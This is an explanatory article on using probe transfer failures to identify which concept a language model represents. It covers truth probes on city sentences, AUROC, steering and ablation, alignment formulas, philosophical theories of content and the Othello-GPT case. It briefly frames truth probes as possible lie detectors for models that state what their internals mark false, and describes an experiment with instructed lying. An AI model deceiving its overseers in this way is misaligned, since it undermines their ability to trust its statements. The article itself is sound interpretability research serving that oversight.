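# Using probe transfer failures to find which concept a model actually represents

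## Probes, steering vectors and transfer tests

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing the text. Researchers use probes to find out what information a language model represents, and they use a related tool, the steering vector, to change what the model does. Part of the interest in probes comes from AI safety, because a truth probe might detect when a model states something that its internal computation marks as false. Both tools depend on labelled examples that a person has chosen, and more than one concept usually fits the labels.

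Sentences about cities show the difficulty. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a dataset from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", pairing each large city once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on these sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly.

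A high probe score on this dataset does not show that the model represents truth, because "true", "commonly asserted" and "names a matching city and country" would all label the sentences the same way. "The city of Paris is in France" fits all three descriptions, and "The city of Baghdad is in China" fits none. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", and they suggest that some models may instead represent a "close association" between city and country. Other sentences can distinguish these concepts. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false although the city and country match, and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true although hardly anyone says it. A probe's behaviour on such sentences is therefore a clue to which concept it has picked up.

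### Activations, layers and positions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer and every token position the model holds a list of *d* numbers, called an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe how each layer adds to the list it receives (leaving out some rescaling steps):

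h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and *d* = 4,096, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, each a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector of length 1 in that space. The projection of an activation h on a direction u is the sum u · h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + …, which measures how far the activation lies along u.

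Training a probe requires choosing a layer and a token position. Studies of truth mostly use the last token, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so only the last can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark used the closing full stop. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, and sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. The right layer also varies with the task. Poulis and colleagues could decode the correctness of arithmetic only at much later layers than the truth of sentences about cities.

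### Finding a direction

The probe of Poulis and colleagues is a logistic probe:

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here μ is the average activation over the training sentences, w is a list of *d* weights, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so a positive score w · (h − μ) means "more likely true than not". Training adjusts w to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city sentences and tested on 478 others. A separate test set is essential because 4,096 weights can fit practically any labelling of 1,116 points, including a random one. Barez and colleagues also recommend training a second probe on random labels to see how much of the first probe's performance comes from its flexibility.

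A difference-of-means direction needs no training at all:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the true sentences and μ₋ that of the false ones. One can use v as a probe by projecting activations on it.

Logistic training and the difference of means can give different directions even when both classify well. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the reason with two features, "cat" and "happy". In an invented two-dimensional example, "cat" shifts the activation by (1, 0) and "happy" shifts it by (0.6, 0.8). Projecting on (1, 0) detects cats poorly because a happy text without a cat still scores 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) work better because "cat" adds 1 to the score and "happy" adds 0. The best weights for reading "cat" therefore point in a somewhat different direction from the shift that "cat" produces. Logistic training tends towards these reading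 weights, while the difference of means recovers (1, 0) if happy texts are equally common with and without cats.

### Steering and ablation

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to activations while the model runs:

h̃ = h + c v

The number c sets the strength, and the model continues computing from h̃ instead of h. The vector v is usually a difference of means, but it can also be the weights of a trained probe.

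Marks and Tegmark tested both vectors on LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model. They showed it a statement of the form "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", followed by "This statement is:", and compared the probabilities it gave to TRUE and FALSE. They then added a vector derived from the city sentences to the activations of false translations. The difference-of-means vector closed 77% of the gap between the model's answers on false and true translations. The logistic direction from the same city sentences closed only 13%, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally accurately. This fits the cat example, since weights that are good for reading a concept are not necessarily a good direction to push along.

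Directional ablation removes a component where steering adds one. For a direction u of length 1,

h̃ = h − (u · h) u

so that with u = (1, 0) the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). If the behaviour under study then disappears, the component along u was contributing to it. If the behaviour survives, less follows. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold a redundant copy of the same information elsewhere, and that removal can damage other concepts as well.

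### Scoring a probe on new data

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true sentences the scores 2.1 and 0.4, and two false sentences the scores 0.9 and −1.3. There are four true–false pairs:

| True sentence | False sentence | True one higher? |
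|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2.1 | −1.3 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | no |
| 0.4 | −1.3 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means inversion, where the probe separates the classes but ranks them backwards, as the city probe did on negated sentences in layers 4 to 10. Adding 5 to all four scores doesn't change the AUROC, but accuracy with the cut-off at zero falls from 75% to 50% because the probe now classifies everything as true. This makes the AUROC convenient for tests on new data, where a change of topic or wording can shift every activation by a similar amount.

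To test transfer, researchers train a probe on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. Repeating this for every pair of datasets fills a transfer matrix, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. The diagonal cells hold each probe's score on new examples from its own dataset. Some charts swap the axes; Marks and Tegmark, for example, put the training data on the horizontal axis. Poulis and colleagues use nine tasks, which gives 81 cells for each layer and prompt.

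An off-diagonal cell is hard to interpret without the diagonal cell in the same column. One of the nine tasks uses sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and another uses the same sentence with a list of five cities. The two-city probe reached only 0.57 on the five-city sentences. A probe trained on five-city sentences reached 0.82 there, so a linear probe could recover a good deal about their truth that the two-city probe missed. If the diagonal score had also been near 0.5, we could not have concluded anything about the two-city probe from the failed transfer. The matrix need not be symmetric, since a probe trained on varied sentences may work on plain ones even when the reverse fails. Steering vectors allow the same kind of test, and the step from cities to Spanish words is an example.

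The datasets in a transfer test may differ in several respects. A change of domain keeps the task but replaces the subject matter, such as companies instead of cities. A change of language replaces nearly every token but is meant to keep the meaning. A change of format keeps the content but alters the text around it, for instance by turning a statement into a question. Several things usually change together. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it, the probed token also changed from a full stop to a colon. For simple city facts, the new truth directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones, particularly in early and middle layers. Replacing the final colon with a full stop hardly moved the new directions, which rules out the colon as the main cause. Dropping the word "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for bare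 statements, so the question at the front was not enough to cause the shift by itself. A meaningless prefix of the same length, "Green table running bright.", also shifted the directions, but by less.

### Three meanings of "the model represents X"

Researchers who write that a model represents X may mean that a probe can decode X from the activations, that X accounts for much of the variation in them, or that the model uses X in producing its output. Experiments have shown that each of these can be true without the others.

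Decodability is the easiest claim to establish and the weakest. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable its information is. But a probe can succeed by using anything that correlates with its labels. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of grammatical category. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so a probe that detects only word identity will still get most categories right.

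A probe can be reversed to predict the activations from X. The score is R², the proportion of the activations' total variance that X explains, and *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives the formal definition. Shen and colleagues applied this approach to wav2vec2, a speech model. Leaving speech sounds out of the reverse prediction hurt it more than leaving out the speaker, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%. Similarly, Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction at layer 25 carried 17% of the variance for plain city sentences but 3.3% for two-city counting sentences, even though probes on the counting sentences reached an AUROC of about 1.0.

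Whether a model uses a concept is a causal question, so testing it requires an intervention. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count shapes, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the count changed to match. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the image patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same patches, but swapping activations could change the answer from 1 to 2. A model can also use a feature that explains little of the variance in its activations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex. It reported both perfectly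 on new data, although the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the complex one about 5%.

Brains show the same gap between what can be decoded and what is used. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. A probe transfer matrix measures only decodability, while steering and ablation give evidence about what the model uses.

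### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes and steering vectors both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version is false, since language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example, and the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can reply to any counterexample that they never claimed every feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one place in the model, one feature and one dataset at a time.

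A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues cite linear probes on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy when researchers labelled the pieces black or white, but 99% when they labelled the same pieces "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move.

For transfer, what matters is whether the direction stays the same from one context to another. In the classic example, the step from "queen" to "king" runs parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this with the cosine α between the difference-of-means directions for one concept in two contexts, such as square versus circle among red shapes and among blue shapes. They show that a probe built on the red shapes makes errors on the blue ones at a rate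 of roughly

Φ(−α · D / 2s)

where D is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, s is the spread of the blue scores along the probe, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores and a cut-off reset to the midpoint of the blue classes. If D is four times s, perfect alignment (α = 1) gives about 2% errors, α = 0.5 gives 16%, and α = 0 gives 50%. At α = −1 the probe is wrong about 98% of the time, which is inversion. Trained networks seldom reach α = 1: in an image network that Yang and colleagues followed through training, the alignment rose and fell and then levelled off well short of it.

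## The argument from a pattern of failures to a concept

When a probe trained on plain city sentences ranks negated ones backwards, an obvious diagnosis is that it tracks whether the city and country match, and not whether the sentence is true. Researchers reach such diagnoses by elimination. They list the concepts that fit the training labels, work out how a probe for each concept would behave on other data, and keep the concept whose pattern agrees with the results. The argument has four premises:

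1. The rival concepts, which give the same labels on the training data, imply different patterns of transfer.
2. The probe reads the direction that the model itself uses.
3. The test data carry the concept with a strong enough signal.
4. The list of rivals contains the right one.

If all four premises hold and the results fit only one rival concept, that rival is the concept the model represents. Weaker premises support a weaker conclusion. For example, without the assumption that the probe reads the model's own direction, we can conclude only what the probe has picked up.

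### Rivals for a film-review probe

To see how the elimination works, suppose someone trains a sentiment probe on film reviews such as "A superb film that won its audience over" (positive) and "A dreadful film that lost its audience" (negative). At least three concepts fit the labels: whether the text contains positive words, whether the writer approves of the film, and whether the text describes a good event. The table gives the AUROC that an ideal probe for each concept would reach, with the first example in each row as the positive class.

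| Test set | Positive class | Negative class | Positive words | Writer approves | Good event described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reviews of the same kind | "A superb film that won its audience over." | "A dreadful film that lost its audience." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negated verdicts | "Not bad, and never dull." | "Not good, and never gripping." | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plots that oppose the verdict | "See it twice. The ship sinks and nobody gets home." | "Skip it. The ship comes in and everybody gets home." | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
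| News reports | "The boat reached the crew in time." | "The boat reached the crew too late." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first row can't distinguish between any of the three concepts. The news reports can't distinguish "positive words" from "writer approves", because neither concept varies between their two classes. On the negated verdicts and the opposed plots, each of the three concepts would produce a different score. Scores of 0.97, 0.08, 0.52 and 0.49 over the four rows would point to "positive words".

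A single row can still mislead, because a probe's score can reflect a mixture of concepts. If the score is an equal blend of positive words and the writer's approval, the two parts cancel on the negated verdicts. The AUROC is then about 0.5, the same as for a probe for "good event described", so this test alone can't distinguish the two. On the opposed plots, the blend's AUROC is near 1 and the good-event probe's is near 0.

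The entries in such a table are judgements about how a concept applies. For example, a sinking ship in a comedy may not count as a bad event. It is safer to fill in the table before running the probe, because otherwise it is easy to adjust the definition of a rival concept until it fits the results.

Some of the rows can't be built for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers can label only well-settled factual claims. On those claims, truth coincides with "true and easily verifiable online", "true and believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". Separating truth from scientific acceptance would require true claims that scientists do not accept, and nobody could label these with confidence.

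Logical consistency can partly make up for the missing labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a truth probe should classify exactly one of those two statements as true. Herrmann and Levinstein think this test is too weak by itself, because other properties, such as truth in some possible world other than ours, are consistent in the same way.

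### Why inversion tells more than chance

An AUROC near 0.5 has many possible explanations, and a researcher can't tell which applies from the score alone. The probe may read something that does not vary between the two classes, or two concepts may cancel out, as in the blended film probe. The model may also encode the right concept along another direction in the new texts, or hardly encode it at all.

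Inversion rules out most of them. If a probe reliably ranks the classes backwards, multiplying its scores by −1 gives a good classifier, so the test activations must carry information about the labels along the probe's direction. This largely establishes the premise about signal strength without training a second probe on the test data. The sign also helps distinguish between candidate concepts. In the film table, only "positive words" implies inversion on negated verdicts, and only "good event described" implies it on the opposed plots.

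Sampling noise rarely looks like inversion. With 100 examples in each class, random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a result of 0.1 would be about ten standard deviations below chance. Chance overlap between unrelated directions is a more plausible cause. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports activations with 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. With so few effective dimensions, two unrelated directions can overlap noticeably, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. One moderate inversion is therefore weaker evidence than the same inversion on several independently built test sets.

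One of their probes shows how an inverted result can help decide between rival explanations of what a probe has learned. They put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements. Under this instruction the user expects false statements, so they labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. If a probe trained on these labels had learned "does what the user expects", it should rank ordinary true statements above ordinary false ones. Instead, its AUROC on ordinary statements was about 0.28, which means it usually ranked the false ones higher. This suggests that the probe had at least partly learned truth itself, but with true statements scored as lies, as in its training labels.

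### How alignment and signal strength produce errors

A probe can also fail when the model encodes the right concept along exactly the same direction in both datasets. The formula of Yang and colleagues for a probe that moves from red shapes to blue ones separates the effect of direction from the effect of signal strength:

transfer error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

Here u is the average activation of the blue squares minus that of the blue circles. Its length ‖u‖ is the distance D above, and σ is the spread s, the standard deviation of the probe's scores within each blue class. As before, α is the cosine between u and the same difference for the red shapes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

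If we place the origin midway between the average blue square and the average blue circle, they lie at u/2 and −u/2. The probe is a unit vector along the red difference, so projecting onto it gives average scores of α‖u‖/2 for squares and −α‖u‖/2 for circles. The probe misclassifies a square when the square's score is below zero. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the error rate for squares is Φ(−α‖u‖/2σ), and by symmetry it is the same for circles.

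| Alignment α | Error with a strong signal (‖u‖/2σ = 2) | Error with a weak signal (‖u‖/2σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 98% | 60% |

In the weak-signal column, a probe with a perfectly shared direction still gets 40% of the cases wrong, which corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.64. Poor transfer can therefore result from a weak signal as well as from a different concept. The diagonal score for the target data helps to distinguish the two. If a probe trained on that data also does badly, a weak signal is the likelier explanation.

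The cosine in the formula compares differences of means. For trained probe weights, Ying and colleagues found that an ordinary cosine explained only 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC between pairs of datasets. The ordinary cosine is affected by thousands of dimensions that barely matter for classification because the activations hardly vary along them. When they weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test data, it explained 98%. This is partly expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained for that dataset and is nearly perfect there, a probe whose scores correlate with its scores will do well too.

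Neuroscience has a precedent for this kind of test. In a 2020 study of the monkey hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, Bernardi and colleagues trained decoders on neural activity from some experimental conditions and tested them on others, a measure they called cross-condition generalization performance. Neuroscientists also use a "parallelism" score, which is the same quantity as α. Yang and colleagues applied both measures to recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the later-stage IT. Decoders for whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs generalized better in IT than in V4. Neuroscientists who use these measures treat good generalization as evidence that an area encodes a variable in an "abstract" format. Poor generalization shows that the format changes between conditions, but it doesn't show that the area encodes some other variable.

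### When the direction depends on the context

A model with two factors shows where intermediate and negative values of α can come from. Let A be the concept and B the context, each equal to +1 or −1. Write the average activation for each combination as

h(A, B) = m + aA p + bB q + cAB r

Here m is the overall average, and p, q and r are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The weights a, b and c give the strength of the concept, of the context and of their product AB, which is +1 when A and B have the same sign. Switching A from −1 to +1 changes the average activation by

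u₊ = 2a p + 2c r in the context B = +1,

u₋ = 2a p − 2c r in the context B = −1.

The dot product of these two vectors is 4(a² − c²), and each has length 2√(a² + c²). Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine:

α = (a² − c²) / (a² + c²)

The weight b no longer appears, so a context can shift all the activations by any amount without changing the concept's direction. α is 1 if there is no product term, 0 if the concept and the product have equal weights, and −1 if there is a product term but no concept term.

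The product is often one of the rival concepts. For the city sentences, let A be truth and let B be +1 for plain sentences and −1 for negated ones. AB is +1 for "The city of Paris is in France", which is true and plain, and also for "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. AB is +1 exactly when the city and country match. So "truth, with its sign reversed by negation" and "the city and country match" describe the same variable, and α measures how strongly the model encodes truth compared with matching.

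So even an inversion does not show that the model lacks a representation of truth. For example, if a = 1, c = 2 and the noise is σ = 1 in every direction, then α = −0.6, and a difference-of-means probe trained on plain sentences points along p + 2r. This probe misclassifies about 1% of plain sentences and 91% of negated ones, whereas a probe along p alone would misclassify 16% of each. Training the difference-of-means probe on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences recovers p, because the product terms cancel in the average.

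Ying and colleagues make the same point about language models. They call it "flawed" to infer from failed transfer that there is no general truth direction, because the probe may have missed one that exists. A probe they trained on all their datasets together performed well on each of them. Researchers dispute how often networks contain product terms that their training did not call for, but one such term is enough to make the inference invalid.

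The example also shows that the premise about the model's own direction assumes a lot. A probe along p misclassifies 16% of plain sentences, one along r misclassifies 2%, and one along the mixture misclassifies 1%, so training favours the mixture regardless of what the model's later layers do. If those layers use only p, the model can often answer questions about negated sentences correctly while the probe assigns those sentences the wrong labels.

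Researchers can test this with an intervention, adding p and r to the activations separately to see which one changes the model's answers. They need data from both contexts to find the two directions, because plain sentences alone give only their mixture. Classification accuracy can't replace the intervention. In Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment, two directions that classified about equally well had very different effects on the model's answers.

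### The disjunction problem

Philosophers have long worried that the list of rivals is incomplete, or that no test can choose between them. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor describes a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, small black dots are mostly flies, so a frog that snaps at any small black dot catches as many flies as one that snaps only at flies, and natural selection favours both equally. Does the brain state that triggers the snap represent flies or small black dots?

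Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Fodor's 1984 work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental state that dogs usually cause and that a fox sometimes causes in poor light. The fox has caused a mistake if the state means "dog", but not if it means "dog or fox". A theory on which a state means whatever causes it gives no obvious reason to prefer "dog".

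When a probe trained on plain sentences about cities and countries puts the activation for a false negated sentence on the "true" side, the model may represent truth and have made a mistake, or it may represent whether the city and country match, and be right that they do. We can't tell which from the plain sentences, because a plain sentence is true exactly when its city and country match.

Fodor connects the difference to counterfactuals. If frogs were selected for snapping at flies, selection would not have favoured them in a world where the black dots were mostly BB pellets. A test set that separates two rivals resembles such a world. But a transfer test shows what a finished model's internal state responds to, while Fodor's counterfactual is about the process that produced the frog. A frog that evolved to catch flies may still snap at a pellet, which shows what triggers its internal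 state but not what the state is for. The closer analogue of Fodor's counterfactual would be to retrain the network on data that separates the rivals and see whether the same feature develops.

*Darwin and Disjunction* argues that evolution can narrow down what a state represents further than Fodor allows. It holds that a representational state appears as a solution to a selection problem only under particular descriptions, and that fields such as foraging theory depend on choosing the right description. On this view, "food" may explain the frog's success in a way that "black dot" does not. It is not clear that this reply helps with language models. Their basic training rewards correct predictions of the next token, and it helps with that to know both what is true and what people commonly assert.

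Another reply is based on how many different ways the same internal state can be triggered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with Fred Dretske's case of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets have then either wrongly indicated low oxygen or correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske proposed that a creature represents the distant condition only if it can learn new ways of detecting it, because there is then no fixed list of nearer cues that the state could represent instead.

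Testing probes across languages and formats helps separate meaning from surface cues. The Spanish, Chinese and English versions of a sentence have few surface cues in common, so a probe that works on all of them probably detects something closer to the meaning. A sceptic can still say that it detects a long list of cues joined by "or". Barry Loewer objected to Dretske that a creature stops learning when it dies, at which point the list of cues is complete. A trained network with fixed weights has also stopped learning, so its list could also be complete. The single concept is usually the better explanation because it is simpler and implies success in languages that nobody has tested yet, but the data do not rule out the list.

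Any rival in the film table can be made to fit in the same way. "Positive words in reviews, the writer's approval everywhere else" is a concept of a sort, and with enough clauses such a concept will fit any set of scores. Researchers can guard against this by requiring that a rival correctly predict scores on new test sets that they didn't use to formulate it. The opposite danger is that the model represents a natural concept nobody has thought of. Probes of the Othello-playing model did poorly when researchers labelled the pieces "black" and "white", and improved when they switched to "mine" and "yours".

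According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the disjunction problem has no generally accepted solution. A representation may also have no single correct content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* criticizes theories that allow several contents where science and common sense allow one. Its example is a group of neurons (TSDN) whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. Bergman (2024), by contrast, argues that a theory of content can accept some indeterminacy. If a model's training never separated "true" from "commonly asserted", there may have been no fact about which one it represented. A transfer test would still show how the model's feature extends to new cases, but the researcher should not assume that either label had been correct before the test.

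### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brings this philosophical debate to probes. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if three conditions hold:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

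Harding takes these conditions from existing theories in the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

Probe transfer mainly tests the information condition, which is easy to satisfy because correlations are easy to find, an objection recorded in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out a stricter notion of information, also from Dretske. A state carries the information that p if the probability of p given the state is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold.

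Those background conditions matter for transfer. In another of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them, and the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor, even though the bell itself works as before. Similarly, a probe can depend on a correlation in its training data that disappears in a new dataset, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

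The condition on misrepresentation points to an ambiguity in the elimination argument. A transfer failure may mean that the probe reads another concept, or that the model has the right concept and misapplies it to unfamiliar text. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain this by saying that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. On this explanation, the model represents parts of speech but misrepresents this word. Harding lists a shift in the distribution of inputs among the causes of such errors, and a transfer test deliberately introduces such a shift.

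The model's answers can help show whether the model misrepresents a sentence or the probe reads something else. Suppose the probe marks a false sentence as true. If the model also treats the sentence as true, and correcting the activation corrects its answer, then misrepresentation is a good explanation. If the model still answers correctly, the probe has probably read something that does not determine the answer. Without the intervention, agreement between probe and answer is weaker evidence, because both could depend on the same misleading cue.

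*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure, but it adopts close relatives of the other two conditions. Comparing the probe's errors with the model's still helps to locate the fault, whichever definition of representation is right.

### Is uniformity a fair demand?

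Herrmann and Levinstein set a higher standard for beliefs than Harding does for linguistic properties. They ask that a belief-like representation be accurate, coherent, used by the model, and uniform. A uniform representation encodes truth the same way across subject areas, so that one "decoding schema" works for cities, numbers and job applicants. If the model uses the same line in activation space but reverses the direction for some subjects, they count this as a different schema, so an inverted probe is evidence against uniformity.

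Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for wanting uniformity are largely practical. People want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know, and they have no labels to train a new probe on those questions. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth with a separate mechanism for each kind of sentence. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect it to look different as methods improve. If the truth of more complex sentences appeared predictably at later layers, a method that followed it from layer to layer could still be highly uniform.

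The demand is fair for a lie detector that has to work on new subjects, because a probe that needs fresh labels for every domain is useless where nobody has labels. But it is too strong as a condition for the model representing truth at all, if it requires one fixed direction. Take the two-factor model with a = 0, so that negation reverses the truth direction. No linear probe along p or r works for both affirmative and negated sentences. But the model also encodes B, whether the sentence is negated, and multiplying AB by B gives A. A later layer that could do this multiplication would have full access to truth.

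If a schema is flexible enough to contain a separate rule for each domain, almost any representation will pass as uniform. A reasonable compromise is to require the schema to specify in advance how to read a new domain without labels from it. "Reverse the score if the sentence is negated" meets this requirement, but "use whichever direction works best here" doesn't, because finding the best direction takes labels from the new domain.

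There are also reasons not to expect perfect alignment from ordinary training. Yang and colleagues derive the final alignment in a simplified two-layer linear network:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here ν is the ratio c²/a², the strength of the product term relative to the concept, measured in the network's inputs (νₓ) and in its training targets (ν_y). With νₓ = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, the alignment settles at 0.82. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no product term, so context dependence in the training data can be enough to make the direction depend on context.

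The network's nonlinear steps can reduce the alignment further. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks of this simplified kind, two common types of nonlinearity never increase the size of α and generally shrink it. They tested this on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, by removing the nonlinearity from the MLP just before the activations they measured. The concepts were 18 language contrasts, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation, each with 80 word pairs. Alignment rose for all 18, and probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

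Requiring α = 1 would therefore rule out many concepts that a network represents well enough for practical use. A more sensible test is how much error a given misalignment causes, which depends on signal strength as well as α. Even perfect uniformity would not show that the concept is truth, because "accepted by the scientific community" could also have one fixed direction in every domain.

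## Tests on models whose concept is known

The elimination argument is easiest to check on a model that researchers already understand or in which they planted the concept themselves. The best-documented case is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Probes trained on one player's turns gave inverted predictions on the other's, and a later intervention confirmed the concept that the inversion suggested.

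### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move flips every line of opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times in a game. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training games were made up of random legal moves, and the data did not describe the board.

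To test whether the network kept track of the board anyway, the researchers trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4% of the squares wrong, while probes with one layer of nonlinear units got only 1.7% wrong. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probes' labels matched a different board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. The network seemed to represent the board and use it to predict moves, but not to encode it along linear directions in its activations.

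*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the representation is linear after all, under different labels. Nanda had first trained one linear probe on black's moves (the odd ones) and another on white's (the even ones). Each was nearly perfect on its own player's moves. With "black" and "white" swapped in its output, each also worked fairly well on the other player's moves, though less well in the corners. The two probes' colour directions were almost exactly opposite.

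The network therefore encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a single linear probe works for all moves:

| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the commonest state of the square at that move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
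| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

This is the two-factor model from the previous section with a = 0. For an occupied square, let A be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let B be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then AB is +1 exactly when the disc belongs to the player to move. The network encodes AB and has no separate term for A, so the difference between a black and a white disc is 2c r on black's turns and −2c r on white's. The alignment is therefore −1, and a probe for "black" trained on odd turns gives inverted predictions on even ones.

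Pooling the two contexts recovers a general direction only if one exists. Here the differences 2c r and −2c r cancel, so a linear probe for "black" has almost no signal to use. It can still recognise empty squares, because emptiness doesn't depend on whose turn it is. Over a whole game, slightly more than half the squares are occupied on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%, close to the 75% in the table. A nonlinear probe can do better by multiplying AB by B, which gives A. Its high score on "black" and "white" probably comes from this calculation in the probe, not from how the network stores the board.

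Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these directions. They took 1,000 positions, chose a disc to flip in each, and added the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. They compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's N most probable moves, counting as errors both illegal moves on the network's list and legal moves missing from it. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The earlier method, which adjusted activations through the nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12. The result also supports the labels "mine" and "yours", because adding "mine" has to make a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn. A direction that stood for "black" would have produced the wrong board whenever white was to move.

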